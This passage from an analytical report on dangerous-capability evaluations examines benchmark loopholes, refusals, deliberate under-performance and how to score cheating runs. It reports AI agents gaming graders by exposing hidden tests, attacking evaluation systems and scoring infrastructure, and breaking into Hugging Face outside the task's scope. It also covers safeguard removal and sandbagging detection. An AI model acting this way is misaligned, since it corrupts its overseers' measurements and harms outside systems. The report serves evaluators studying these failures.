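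*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two more loopholes that the developers found in their own benchmark. One affected tasks that required the agent to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The scoring program checked only whether the server had been contacted, so agents passed by contacting it directly. The developers became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-4o kept passing a fairly complex task of this kind. They changed the server to accept traffic only from the application.

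Other tasks required the agent to extract information from a database by inserting its own commands into the application's queries. The scoring program checked the database's log for a command that makes the database pause, which attackers use to infer hidden data from response times. Agents could pass by placing the command where the database would never run it. In the new version, agents must retrieve a specific piece of data.

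After these changes, success rates fell by up to 10% for the forbidden-server loophole and up to 32.5% for the database one. These figures must be relative declines or refer to a smaller set of tasks, because the changes affected only three and nine of the benchmark's 40 tasks and so could lower a total score by at most 7.5 and 22.5 percentage points. Some of the 32.5% drop may come from added difficulty. Retrieving data takes more work than running a command that causes a pause, so an agent that had managed a genuine pause under the old rule could fail under the new one.

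Some of the faults that Zhu and colleagues fixed took no ingenuity to exploit. Two tasks counted a failed login as a success, and another let anyone open the administrator's page without a password.

### Checking which flaw the agent exploited

ExploitGym contains 898 tasks based on real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs such as media players and encryption tools, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, often crashing the program. It then has to turn the flaw into an attack that runs code without permission.

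Wang and colleagues put a newly generated flag where only an attacker with that kind of control should be able to read it, so the agent gains nothing by crashing or flooding the target. But real programs often have several flaws, and the agent might reach the flag through an easier one than intended, or by reproducing a published attack.

A captured flag therefore counts as a success only if a second AI agent, the judge, decides that the attack used the intended flaw. The judge reads the task, the transcript and the files that the agent produced. These are the results with the software's standard defences switched off:

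| Model | Captured flags | Accepted by the judge | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 22% |
| All | 575 | 369 | 206 | 36% |

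The judge hardly changes the models' ranking, but it changes the gaps between them. Mythos Preview captured 8% more flags than GPT-5.5 and had 31% more successes. Claude Opus 4.6 captured four times as many flags as Opus 4.7 but had only about twice as many successes.

Most of the rejected attacks were probably very different from the flooded server, because when Wang and colleagues read transcripts, they usually found that the agent had noticed a more powerful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. Less often, the agent decided that the intended flaw was unusable and searched for a new one. Wang and colleagues regard finding another flaw as an important sign of capability, but their main score counts only attacks on the intended flaw. This makes the models easier to compare, and defenders may want to know how serious a particular flaw is.

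Language model judges can make mistakes, so two of the researchers labelled 58 attacks by hand to estimate how often this happens. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. The Claude judge wrongly accepted the other two attacks, each of which had used an unrelated flaw.

For five of the seven models, both judges assessed every captured flag. They agreed on 294 of 313, and people settled the other 19. Only the Claude judge assessed the runs by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. It had wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 unrelated attacks in the hand-labelled sample. If it made errors at the same rate on Mythos Preview's runs, about 5 of that model's 157 successes would be mistakes. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two errors, but the judge's error rate would have to be far higher to change the overall result.

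Requiring the agent to use the intended flaw affects scores more than the judge's errors do. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 13% of the 898 tasks, but it would have scored 23% if capturing the flag had been enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's internal version of ExploitGym did not check whether the agent had used the intended flaw. Two evaluators can therefore report very different scores for the same model on tasks with the same name.

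Lee and Brumley avoid AI judges because they consider them biased and inaccurate. Their program checks that an ExploitBench agent has triggered the right flaw by running the agent's attack on both the vulnerable and the repaired software. If both versions crash in the same way, the repaired flaw was not the cause. This check is repeatable, but it requires a working copy of each version.

CyberBinGym combines such a comparison with human review. Its agents get only the compiled versions of a program from before and after a repair, without source code or a description of the flaw. An automated check tests whether an agent can trigger the flaw that the repair fixed, and a separate test requires it to capture a flag. Wijayadi and colleagues then read the transcripts and reject any flag that the agent took directly from the test environment or obtained with a command feature already built into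 the target.

Unlike ExploitGym, CyberBinGym accepts attacks on flaws other than the intended one. In 7 of its 26 successful runs, the repair influenced the agent's search but did not reveal the flaw the agent eventually exploited. Wijayadi and colleagues counted these runs as successes because they wanted to know whether an agent given the repaired version to study could break into the old one through any flaw.

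## Failing a test without lacking the skill

Claude Mythos Preview failed 741 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, but not all of those failures show a lack of hacking skill. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and the model ran out of time in about a quarter of its runs. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant difficulty. To detect it, evaluators usually have to rerun the test with one condition changed, such as the time limit or the answer format.

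### Impossible tasks and wrong answer keys

The flaws in ExploitGym's tasks come from real software, and some real flaws let an attacker crash a program but never run code. Wang and colleagues don't have a working attack for every task, so they can't say exactly which ones are impossible. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports an email in which they estimate that 60–70% of the tasks are solvable with the standard defences switched off.

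By that estimate, between 539 and 629 tasks are solvable. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all tasks but 25–29% of the solvable ones. The impossible tasks would account for 36–48% of its failures. Leaving them out raises every model's score by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. But an evaluator who compared the raw score with a fixed threshold could be misled, because even a perfect agent would score only 60–70%.

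A successful run proves that a task is possible. Agents solved 239 of the tasks (27%) in at least one run, so at least that share is solvable. A reference solution for each task would show whether the rest are possible too, but writing them would take a lot of expert work, and agents might find the solutions online.

The share of tasks that can be solved also depends on the settings. Wang and colleagues switched on the standard defences and reran the tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157. Some of the other 112 may have become impossible, and others only harder.

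Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the flaw unusable. That judgment is correct on an impossible task, but stopping gets the same zero as giving up on a solvable one. Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per task and succeeded on 7, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and succeeded on 15. The newer model may have been less persistent rather than less skilled. An evaluator could test this by telling Opus 4.7 to keep trying.

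According to the software developer Simon Willison, impossible tasks led agents in a July 2026 OpenAI run to look for ways to cheat. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the agents then targeted the scoring system.

Similarly, a model that knows the subject loses the mark on a multiple-choice question if the answer key is wrong. One WMDP question, reprinted by O'Brien and colleagues, asks why it is hard to distinguish natural epidemics from deliberate attacks. The key gives option A, which attributes the difficulty to unreliable data and secrecy. But option C, which mentions the age of the ancient reports, is also plausible, so a historian could reasonably choose option D, "Both A and C".

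Errors in the answer key lower the scores of the most knowledgeable models the most. If the key is wrong on 5% of questions, a model that knows 90% of the answers loses about 4.5 points, while one that knows 20% loses about 1 point. Evaluators can find such errors by having an expert check the questions on which several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key.

### Refusals

Refusals are common in tests of hazardous biology. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models three tasks: designing DNA fragments, programming a laboratory robot, and getting a DNA order past sellers' safety screening. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every version of the screening task, even though the researchers had worded it to hide its purpose. On the robot task, only GPT-5.4 refused at all. The paper reports that every model beat the median human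 expert on all three tasks, but this can apply only to the models that answered.

Evaluators can leave a refusal out of the score or count it as a failure, which treats unwillingness as inability. Liu and colleagues leave refusals out, and flag a result as low-confidence if the model refused at least half of the attempts. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), which tests pathogen genome analysis, also leaves refusals out of its pass rate but reports them separately.

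Leaving refusals out assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. It may not have, because a model is more likely to refuse the most hazardous questions, which may be harder or easier than the rest. If it answers a share *a* of the questions and scores *q* on them, its score with no refusals would lie between these limits:

lowest = *a* × *q*

highest = *a* × *q* + (1 − *a*)

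SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On World-Class Bio, three older OpenAI models scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but they refused more questions. The last two columns below show the formula's results.

| Model | Refused | Score on answered questions | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 16% | 63.2% | 53% | 69% |
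| GPT-5.4 | about 16% | 57.2% | 48% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 16% | 56.2% | 47% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.9% | 53.2% | 51% | 55% |

GPT-5.4 scores 4 points higher than GPT-5.5 if refusals are left out and about 3 points lower if they count as failures. Their ranges of possible scores overlap, so the results can't show which model knows more. Refusals create far more uncertainty on SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, where Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions. It did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered, but its score on the full test could lie anywhere in a range more than 90 points wide.

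Some refusals contain much of the answer. GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of its attempts at the DNA screening task, but it usually still submitted a partly correct answer. On one task in a protein design test, it stated a refusal in every run but still earned marks. Leaving out refusals would leave no data for that task, and counting them as failures would discard marks the model had earned. Grading whatever the model wrote gives a better lower limit on its ability.

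Sometimes a filter outside the model causes the failure. Wang and colleagues ran their main ExploitGym tests with the providers' filters disabled, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 tasks. With OpenAI's default filters back on, it made no progress towards an attack, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. An evaluator who saw only the second result might conclude that the model couldn't hack.

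A blocked request may also come back as an empty answer. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting empty answers separately from explicit refusals. They warn that a developer who tunes a filter can improve a model's safety score without reducing what the model can do.

Disabling the filters doesn't remove refusals that a model learned in training. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 ExploitGym tasks, and GLM-5.1 refused 23. To avoid such refusals, evaluators can test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the safeguards that cause them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this as one way to correct the general tendency of AI risk evaluations to underestimate the worst case.

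Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the effect of safeguards on open-weight models, including five Llama 3 models. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology. With the safeguards removed, compliance rose to as much as 95%, but accuracy on the biology part of WMDP barely changed. The researchers measured accuracy from the probability a model assigned to each answer letter, so refusing couldn't lower its score.

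They then multiplied accuracy by compliance to estimate how much usable help each model would give an attacker. For most of the original models, the result stayed below 0.05 regardless of size, although accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest to 85% for the largest. The estimate describes the original models' behaviour, but it doesn't reflect the growth in knowledge that someone could access by removing the safeguards.

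Removing a model's safeguards can damage the model. Dombrowski and colleagues used two removal methods, one of which typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while the other had little effect. If a model still does well on harmless tasks after its safeguards are removed, a low score is therefore better evidence that it lacks the skill being tested.

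### Unfamiliar formats, weak tools and poor prompts

A model may know the answer but have had little practice with the test's format. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether this explained the lower WMDP scores of their models trained on filtered data, since the filter could have removed multiple-choice questions along with the biology.

They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their biology filter flagged. If the filtered model had been short of practice, it should have gained more than the other. On the robust WMDP questions, the two gained almost the same amount:

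| Model | Before extra practice | After extra practice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.55% | 45.62% | 2.07 points |
| Weakly filtered | 33.87% | 35.83% | 1.96 points |

The gap between the models was 9.7 points before the extra practice and 9.8 points after, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain it. Both models had already seen many questions and answers in their original training, which is probably why more practice helped so little. The result may not apply to models with less of that training or to other formats. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) names tests of hazardous knowledge that vary the answer format and the software around the model as the top priority for extending its research.

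Agents also have to submit their work in a form that the scoring program accepts. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology on the ABC-Bench tasks but sometimes made simple errors, such as wrong indentation in a program. Liu and colleagues corrected errors of this kind before scoring the human experts on the same tasks. Unless the models' errors were corrected too, the comparison understates the models' skill in biology relative to the experts'.

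Feedback on such errors can make a large difference. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a real laboratory robot, and an assistant passed any error messages back to it. All three experiments assembled the DNA, a higher success rate than the model had achieved in simulation. The researchers suspect that the model hadn't always checked its work in the simulator available to it. Three experiments are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the model could do more with modest help than its simulated score indicated.

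ExploitGym may understate ability for similar reasons. Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per task, used a standard prompt for every model except Mythos Preview, and supplied no specialist tools for finding or exploiting flaws. They acknowledge that tailored prompts, more attempts or better tools might have raised the scores.

Small handicaps in a test's set-up can add up to a large one. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI research, considers nine aspects of the set-up, such as the software around the model. If each let a model show 90% of its ability, and the losses were independent, the model would show about 39% of its ability overall (0.9⁹). At 95% each, it would show 63%. The paper notes that the losses are not independent and that strength in one area can compensate for weakness in another, so these figures only illustrate how losses could compound.

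Outside evaluators often have little time to correct such handicaps. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Small budgets of time and computing power

Agents need computing power to reason and recover from mistakes, and evaluators usually cap it by limiting time or the number of tokens. An agent that reaches the cap fails the task even if it was close to a solution.

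AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could move it past a capability threshold. An average attempt at the higher limit cost about $10, which many attackers could afford.

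*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with limits of up to 100 million tokens. Newer models usually gained more from the extra tokens, solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably. A fixed token limit can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses this as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. For the leading models on hacking tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

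Plotting the score against the limit shows whether a test has this problem. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no sign of levelling off on the institute's simulated networks. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model levelled off within the usual limit.

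In ExploitGym, the two-hour limit per task lowered Mythos Preview's score much more than Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%, so Wang and colleagues repeated the test with six hours per task, which they could afford to do only for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had almost all of its roughly 15 successes within half an hour, while Mythos Preview was still succeeding on new tasks well after two hours.

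Together, the models solved 190 different tasks in their two-hour runs, and the six-hour runs brought the total to 239. Some of the 49 additional successes may have come from the second attempt rather than the extra time.

*BioSecBench-Surveillance* counts a run that times out as incorrect, because experts who use the right methods finish well within the limit. That is reasonable for a test where time-outs are rare, but it would be a poor rule for ExploitGym, where they are common and some models can use more time productively.

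Generous conditions can introduce shortcuts. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers on five of the benchmarks and, in one version, told them whether each answer was correct. This feedback is realistic for many hacking tasks, because someone hacking a real system can usually see whether an attack worked. On a knowledge test, however, a model could use it to find the right answer by trial and error. The researchers also ran a version without feedback, which shows how much of the gain depends on it.

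### Deliberate under-performance

A model that holds back without saying so is harder to detect than one that refuses. SecureBio records a refusal when a filter intervenes or when the model declines, wholly or partly, for a stated safety reason. If a model quietly gave a worse answer than it could, SecureBio would score it as wrong, and the result would look like evidence that the model lacked the skill.

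A clumsy attempt to fail on purpose would show up in a multiple-choice score. A model that got only 10 of 100 four-option questions right would be about 3.5 standard deviations below the 25 expected from guessing. It must have recognised many of the right answers and avoided them, unless the answer key or the scoring program was faulty or the wrong options reflected common misconceptions. But a model that guessed at random on questions it could answer would score about 25, the same as one that knew nothing.

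Charnock and colleagues point out that access to a model's written reasoning can help evaluators tell refusal or apparent under-performance from a real limit. For example, they might see the model work out the right answer and then choose another. The absence of such reasoning is weaker evidence of a real limit, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

Evaluators who can train the model can also train it on good answers to a few similar tasks, then test it again on different ones. If its score jumps and the training was too limited to teach the skill, the model probably had the skill already. If the score doesn't change, the model may lack the skill, or the training may have failed to bring it out.

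### Knowledge that a model has but cannot use

Some safeguards are meant to remove knowledge from a model, but a low test score afterwards doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Training can leave the knowledge in place and change only how the model responds to questions that call for it. The model then fails the test, even though a small further change could bring the knowledge back.

Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, trains a finished model so that harmful text produces different internal activity than it did before, while harmless text produces much the same activity. This is meant to scramble the information the model would use to answer. A circuit-broken model may get a question wrong either because it no longer has the relevant knowledge or because the question triggers the disruption.

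The questions that came with a passage containing the answer help to separate these explanations. Filtered models did well on them, but models with circuit breaking did badly, even though they could have found the answer in the passage. Circuit breaking had therefore disrupted their ability to answer questions on the topic, whether or not it had also removed knowledge.

As described earlier, these models recovered after training on Wikipedia text, which is stronger evidence that some knowledge remained. They can't have learned the answers from the text, because the filtered models also trained on it and did not improve.

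Training on biology papers can teach a model the subject from scratch, which makes it a harder test for a safeguard but a less clear test of hidden knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards withstood. None of the models, including those that combined filtering with circuit breaking, resisted an attack that used both this training and a passage containing the answer.

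## How to score a run in which the model took a shortcut

When an agent passes a test by a shortcut, the evaluator has to decide how to score the run, and that decision can greatly change the estimate of the model's ability. In June 2026, counting cheating as failure, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 11 hours. When METR counted cheating as success, the figure was more than 270 hours.

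### Three estimates from one set of runs

These figures are 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. (AISI's time horizons for hacking, described in the previous section, use an 80% success rate instead.) The model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's test as more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

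METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the chance of success P is:

P = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

The parameter *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1 and P is one half, whatever *b* is. This is the same curve as in item response theory, with the logarithm of *h* as the model's ability, the logarithm of *t* as the task's difficulty, and the guessing parameter c set to zero. That is reasonable if an agent can't pass without the skill, since nobody writes a long working program by luck. A loophole breaks that assumption because it can let an agent pass a day-long task as easily as a short one.

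METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR adds that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

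METR's standard practice is to count these runs as failures, but it also tried the two alternatives:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | – |

According to Transformer, the 11.3-hour estimate is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's. A 270-hour task would take a person nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and an 11,400-hour task would take more than five years. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust and relied partly on other evidence to judge the model's risk.

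The interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other two estimates. It covers the uncertainty from the limited number of tasks and runs, and assumes that cheating should be scored as failure. A reader who saw only the first row would therefore think the model's ability was much better known than it was. The standard errors in *FUSE* have the same weakness, because Jin and colleagues calculated them as if they knew the guessing rate.

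### What the model would have done without the shortcut

The three treatments differ in what they imply about how the cheating runs would have ended if the model had not cheated, which nobody observed. Here are 30 invented runs on tasks of three lengths, in which every cheating run passed.

| Task length | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs | Success rate if cheating is failure | Success rate if discarded | Success rate if cheating is success |
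|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 71% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 2 | 6 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Fitting the curve to these numbers gives a horizon of 4 hours if cheating runs count as failures, about 15 hours if the evaluator discards them, and about 2,000 hours if they count as successes.

The last figure is more than 100 times the length of the longest task. With cheating counted as success, the model passes 16-hour tasks almost as often as 1-hour tasks, so the curve is nearly flat and reaches 50% only at lengths far beyond any task the model attempted. METR's figure of more than 270 hours has the same problem, because it is well outside the range in which METR considers its measurements reliable.

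An evaluator who counts cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed all ten cheating runs without the cheat. This is about right if the model works honestly until it is stuck and only then looks for a loophole. It is too harsh if the model takes any loophole it sees, including on tasks it could have done honestly. A model that cheats more would then look less capable than an equally able model that cheats less. Clues in the WMDP biology questions inflated the scores of all seven models that O'Brien and colleagues compared but left their ranking unchanged. Models cheat at different rates, however, so how an evaluator scores cheating could easily change a ranking.

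Evaluators who discard these runs assume that the model would have done as well on them as it did on its honest runs at tasks of the same length. Under that assumption, the model in the invented example would have passed three of the six 16-hour tasks on which it cheated. The assumption is reasonable if the model looks for loopholes before it tries anything else, and if tasks with loopholes are neither easier nor harder than the others. But if the model cheats when it is stuck, the remaining honest runs are the ones that were going well, and the estimate is too high. Evaluators have the same problem when they leave refusals out of a score.

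Discarding shortcut runs also removes most of the evidence about long tasks if that is where the model cheats most. In the example, only four honest runs remain at 16 hours, two successes and two failures. Changing one failure to a success would raise the estimated horizon from 15 hours to about 130, and changing one success to a failure would lower it to about 7. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way, which is why the upper end of its interval is so high.

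Counting cheating as success is right if the model would have passed all ten runs honestly, but that is hard to believe when it failed half of its honest attempts at 16-hour tasks. An evaluator might also argue that, regardless of what the model would have done honestly, the shortcut itself took the skill that the test is meant to measure.

All three treatments count cheating that the evaluator missed as success, so METR's figure of 11.3 hours could be too high as well as too low. An evaluator can remove some of the guesswork by closing the loophole and rerunning the affected tasks, but the model may find another loophole, and long tasks are expensive to repeat.

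How to score a shortcut also depends on what the score is for. If it is meant to show how often the model delivers what a user asked for, a shortcut should count as a failure. A programmer who asks for a working program can't use one that copies the expected answer, even if the model could have written a working one. But a dangerous capability evaluation is meant to show what a model could do for an attacker, so counting every shortcut as a failure may underestimate the model's capability.

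### Whether a shortcut in a hacking test shows hacking skill

Nobody would call extracting the expected answer a way of writing a program. Hacking tests are less clear, because getting around restrictions is what they are meant to measure. The case for giving credit can be set out in four steps:

1. Hacking means making a system do something that its designers tried to prevent.
2. An agent that passes a hacking test by an unintended route has done this.
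3. A real attacker wants to get in and does not mind which route works.
4. The pass is therefore evidence of the skill that the test is meant to measure, and the evaluator should count it.

The first step is a fair rough definition of hacking, but it includes acts that take almost no skill. For example, GPT-4o knocked a server offline by flooding it with random data, which the server's designers did not want.

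The second step confuses the people who designed the target with the people who designed the exercise. An agent that copies a flag from a published walkthrough defeats the purpose of the exercise but does nothing to the target. AISI's hacking tasks permit an agent to hack only within a defined scope, and AISI classifies anything outside that scope, or against an explicit rule, as cheating. That definition helps test whether a model respects limits, but it does not settle what the model is able to do, because an agent can break the rules with great skill or none.

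The third step is true of attackers, but it supports the conclusion only if an attacker could take the same route. Attackers don't care which route works, but they can't use a shortcut that exists only in the evaluation environment.

Even if a real attacker could take the same shortcut, a pass shows only the skill that the shortcut required, which may be less than the intended solution required. If an evaluator rates a task as hard because the intended flaw is hard to exploit, and the agent got in through an easier one, full credit would overstate the agent's ability.

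An evaluator mainly needs to establish whether the shortcut would be available to a real attacker. Three kinds of shortcut illustrate this.

**Reading a published answer.** The Cybench exercises come from competitions, and GPT-5 found walkthroughs that people had published for them. A company's network has no walkthrough, so an attacker could not take the same shortcut there, and the pass is not evidence of a threat to such a network. An attacker can, however, look up a published attack on a known flaw in widely used software. An agent that finds such an attack, adapts it and runs it successfully is a threat to everyone who has not yet installed the fix, though it has not shown that it could exploit a flaw nobody has written about.

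The argument for giving credit works well when the agent switches to a different real flaw. The attack still shows hacking skill, and because the programs in ExploitGym are real, an attacker who faced the same version could use the same flaw. The judge rejected 90 of the 210 flags that GPT-5.5 captured, mostly because the agent had used another flaw. Most of those 90 should count in a measure of how often the model can break into a program by any means, but not in a measure of whether it can exploit a particular flaw.

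**Exploiting a fault that exists only in the test.** Examples include the configuration file that accidentally contained a Cybench flag and the hidden tests that GPT-5.6 Sol exposed. Attackers won't find a file of answers on the systems they attack, so these passes should not count towards a score meant to predict real attacks. The technique may still deserve attention, because writing code that forces a grading program to reveal its tests takes some of the same ingenuity as attacking other software.

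Evaluation software runs on real computers, so an attack on it can be evidence about real attacks. AISI describes a hacking task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on a service on the open internet to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. If the model had broken in and found the flag, the pass would not have been evidence that it could solve the exercise, but the break-in would have been good evidence that it could attack a working organisation.

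OpenAI's models took a shortcut by breaking into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack relied on exposed credentials and zero-day flaws, which a sufficiently skilled outside attacker could also have used. A single score cannot show both that the models bypassed the exercise and that they carried out a real attack, so it is better to fail the run on the exercise and report the break-in separately.

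### The set-up error in the Zero Energy test

A case between the last two kinds arose in Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, where a mistake in the network's configuration gave models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, like its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the range in every run that finished. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) counts 11 such runs, plus a twelfth that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short.

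*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range, based on AISI's technical report. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for corporate systems, management and research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Each model started on a machine with a network connection but no login details for the company's systems. AISI told the model only its goal, which was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account in the research section. The hash would give the model control of the Windows machines there.

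AISI intended the models to break into outward-facing machines first and work inwards from there. But the range's router was misconfigured, which let a model forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network. The model could therefore skip the first stage of the attack and directly reach protected internal services, including the domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts and logins.

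The methods that CAISI and Wang and colleagues used to identify unintended solutions are of little help here. Zero Energy has no planted vulnerability, so a judge has no intended flaw to compare the attack with. The model's starting position differed from the plan.

None of METR's three treatments gives a sensible result. If all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs relied on the router fault, counting them as failures would give a success rate of 0%, counting them as successes would give 100%, and discarding them would leave no data. AISI counted the runs as successes but narrowed its claim about what they showed. Thesis9 reports that AISI saw them as effectively a test of "assumed compromise", which starts after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network, although the models had no login details.

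That is a reasonable description, because real attackers often start with a foothold, for instance after an employee opens a malicious attachment. Security companies often make the same assumption when they test a client's network. The models had less access than many such attackers in one respect, because an attacker would often control an employee's account as well as a machine. The result is therefore good evidence about moving from a foothold to control of the research section, but weak evidence about getting into the network from outside.

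A fault like the router's could also exist in a real company, unlike an answer file left in a test folder. When CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and the National Security Agency assessed organisations' networks, one of the ten most common misconfigurations they found was a lack of segmentation, meaning barriers between the parts of a network. They found such weaknesses in many large organisations, including some with mature defences. So the general type of fault is realistic, although a router that accepts forged internal connections may be much rarer than poor segmentation as a whole. AISI also meant Zero Energy to represent a well-defended network, and this fault made it less well defended than planned.

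The range was still hard despite the error. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the extra access, if it had it, was not enough for a model of its ability. Thesis9 notes AISI's caution that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt. The two newer models had to work out for themselves how to forge the connections, and they still had to attack hardened services once they could reach them. According to the technical report that Zorz quotes, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, using knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

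AISI says readers should treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The test setup supports this, since better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide might each have improved the results. The results seem to be a sound floor for an attacker who already has a foothold in a similar network. They are not a floor for an attacker who starts outside, because the router fault may have let the models skip a step at which they would sometimes have failed.

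Other conditions made the range easier than some real networks. Zorz notes that AISI switched off a set of Windows protections because they did not work well inside the simulation. The set includes Credential Guard, which helps keep login secrets from attackers. A method that works only without these protections would fail at a company that uses them. No security staff or AI defenders responded to the attacks. The effect of the network's small size is harder to judge, since a smaller network offers fewer ways in but also takes less exploring.

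The error also affects how strongly the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which applies to a model that meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can develop working zero-day attacks of all severity levels on many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. The second is that it can devise a novel attack on a hardened target and carry it out end to end, given only a general goal. Thesis9 reports that AISI sees its result as evidence for the second condition. The models were given only a goal, and their experiments and home-made tools are strong evidence that the strategies were novel. The evidence that the attacks were end-to-end is weaker, because the router fault let the models skip the first stage.

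AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version of the range, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. If a model does about as well from both, the first stage was not much of an obstacle, and the router fault probably made little difference to the December result. If it succeeds from the foothold but often fails from outside, the fault contributed a lot to the perfect record.

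## Finding shortcuts in test items and transcripts

Evaluators have to find a shortcut before they can decide how to score it. Before a test, they can check the questions, the environment and the scoring program for flaws that a model could exploit. Afterwards, they can search the transcripts to see what a particular model did.

### Screening multiple-choice questions

Schools have long used lists of common flaws to edit exam questions. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that automates this. An evaluator gives the tool a set of questions with their options and answer key. It returns a score for each of three types of flaw and comments on individual questions.

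The first flaw is contamination, meaning that the question is already online. The tool searches Google for the question with its correct answer, and GPT-5 checks whether any result contains the same or nearly the same question. A page that only explains the relevant fact doesn't count.

The tool starts with a choices-only test. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone and then guess what the question was. The tool flags the question if most of them choose the right option but guess a different question. If they guess the question correctly, the tool treats their answers as based on knowledge.

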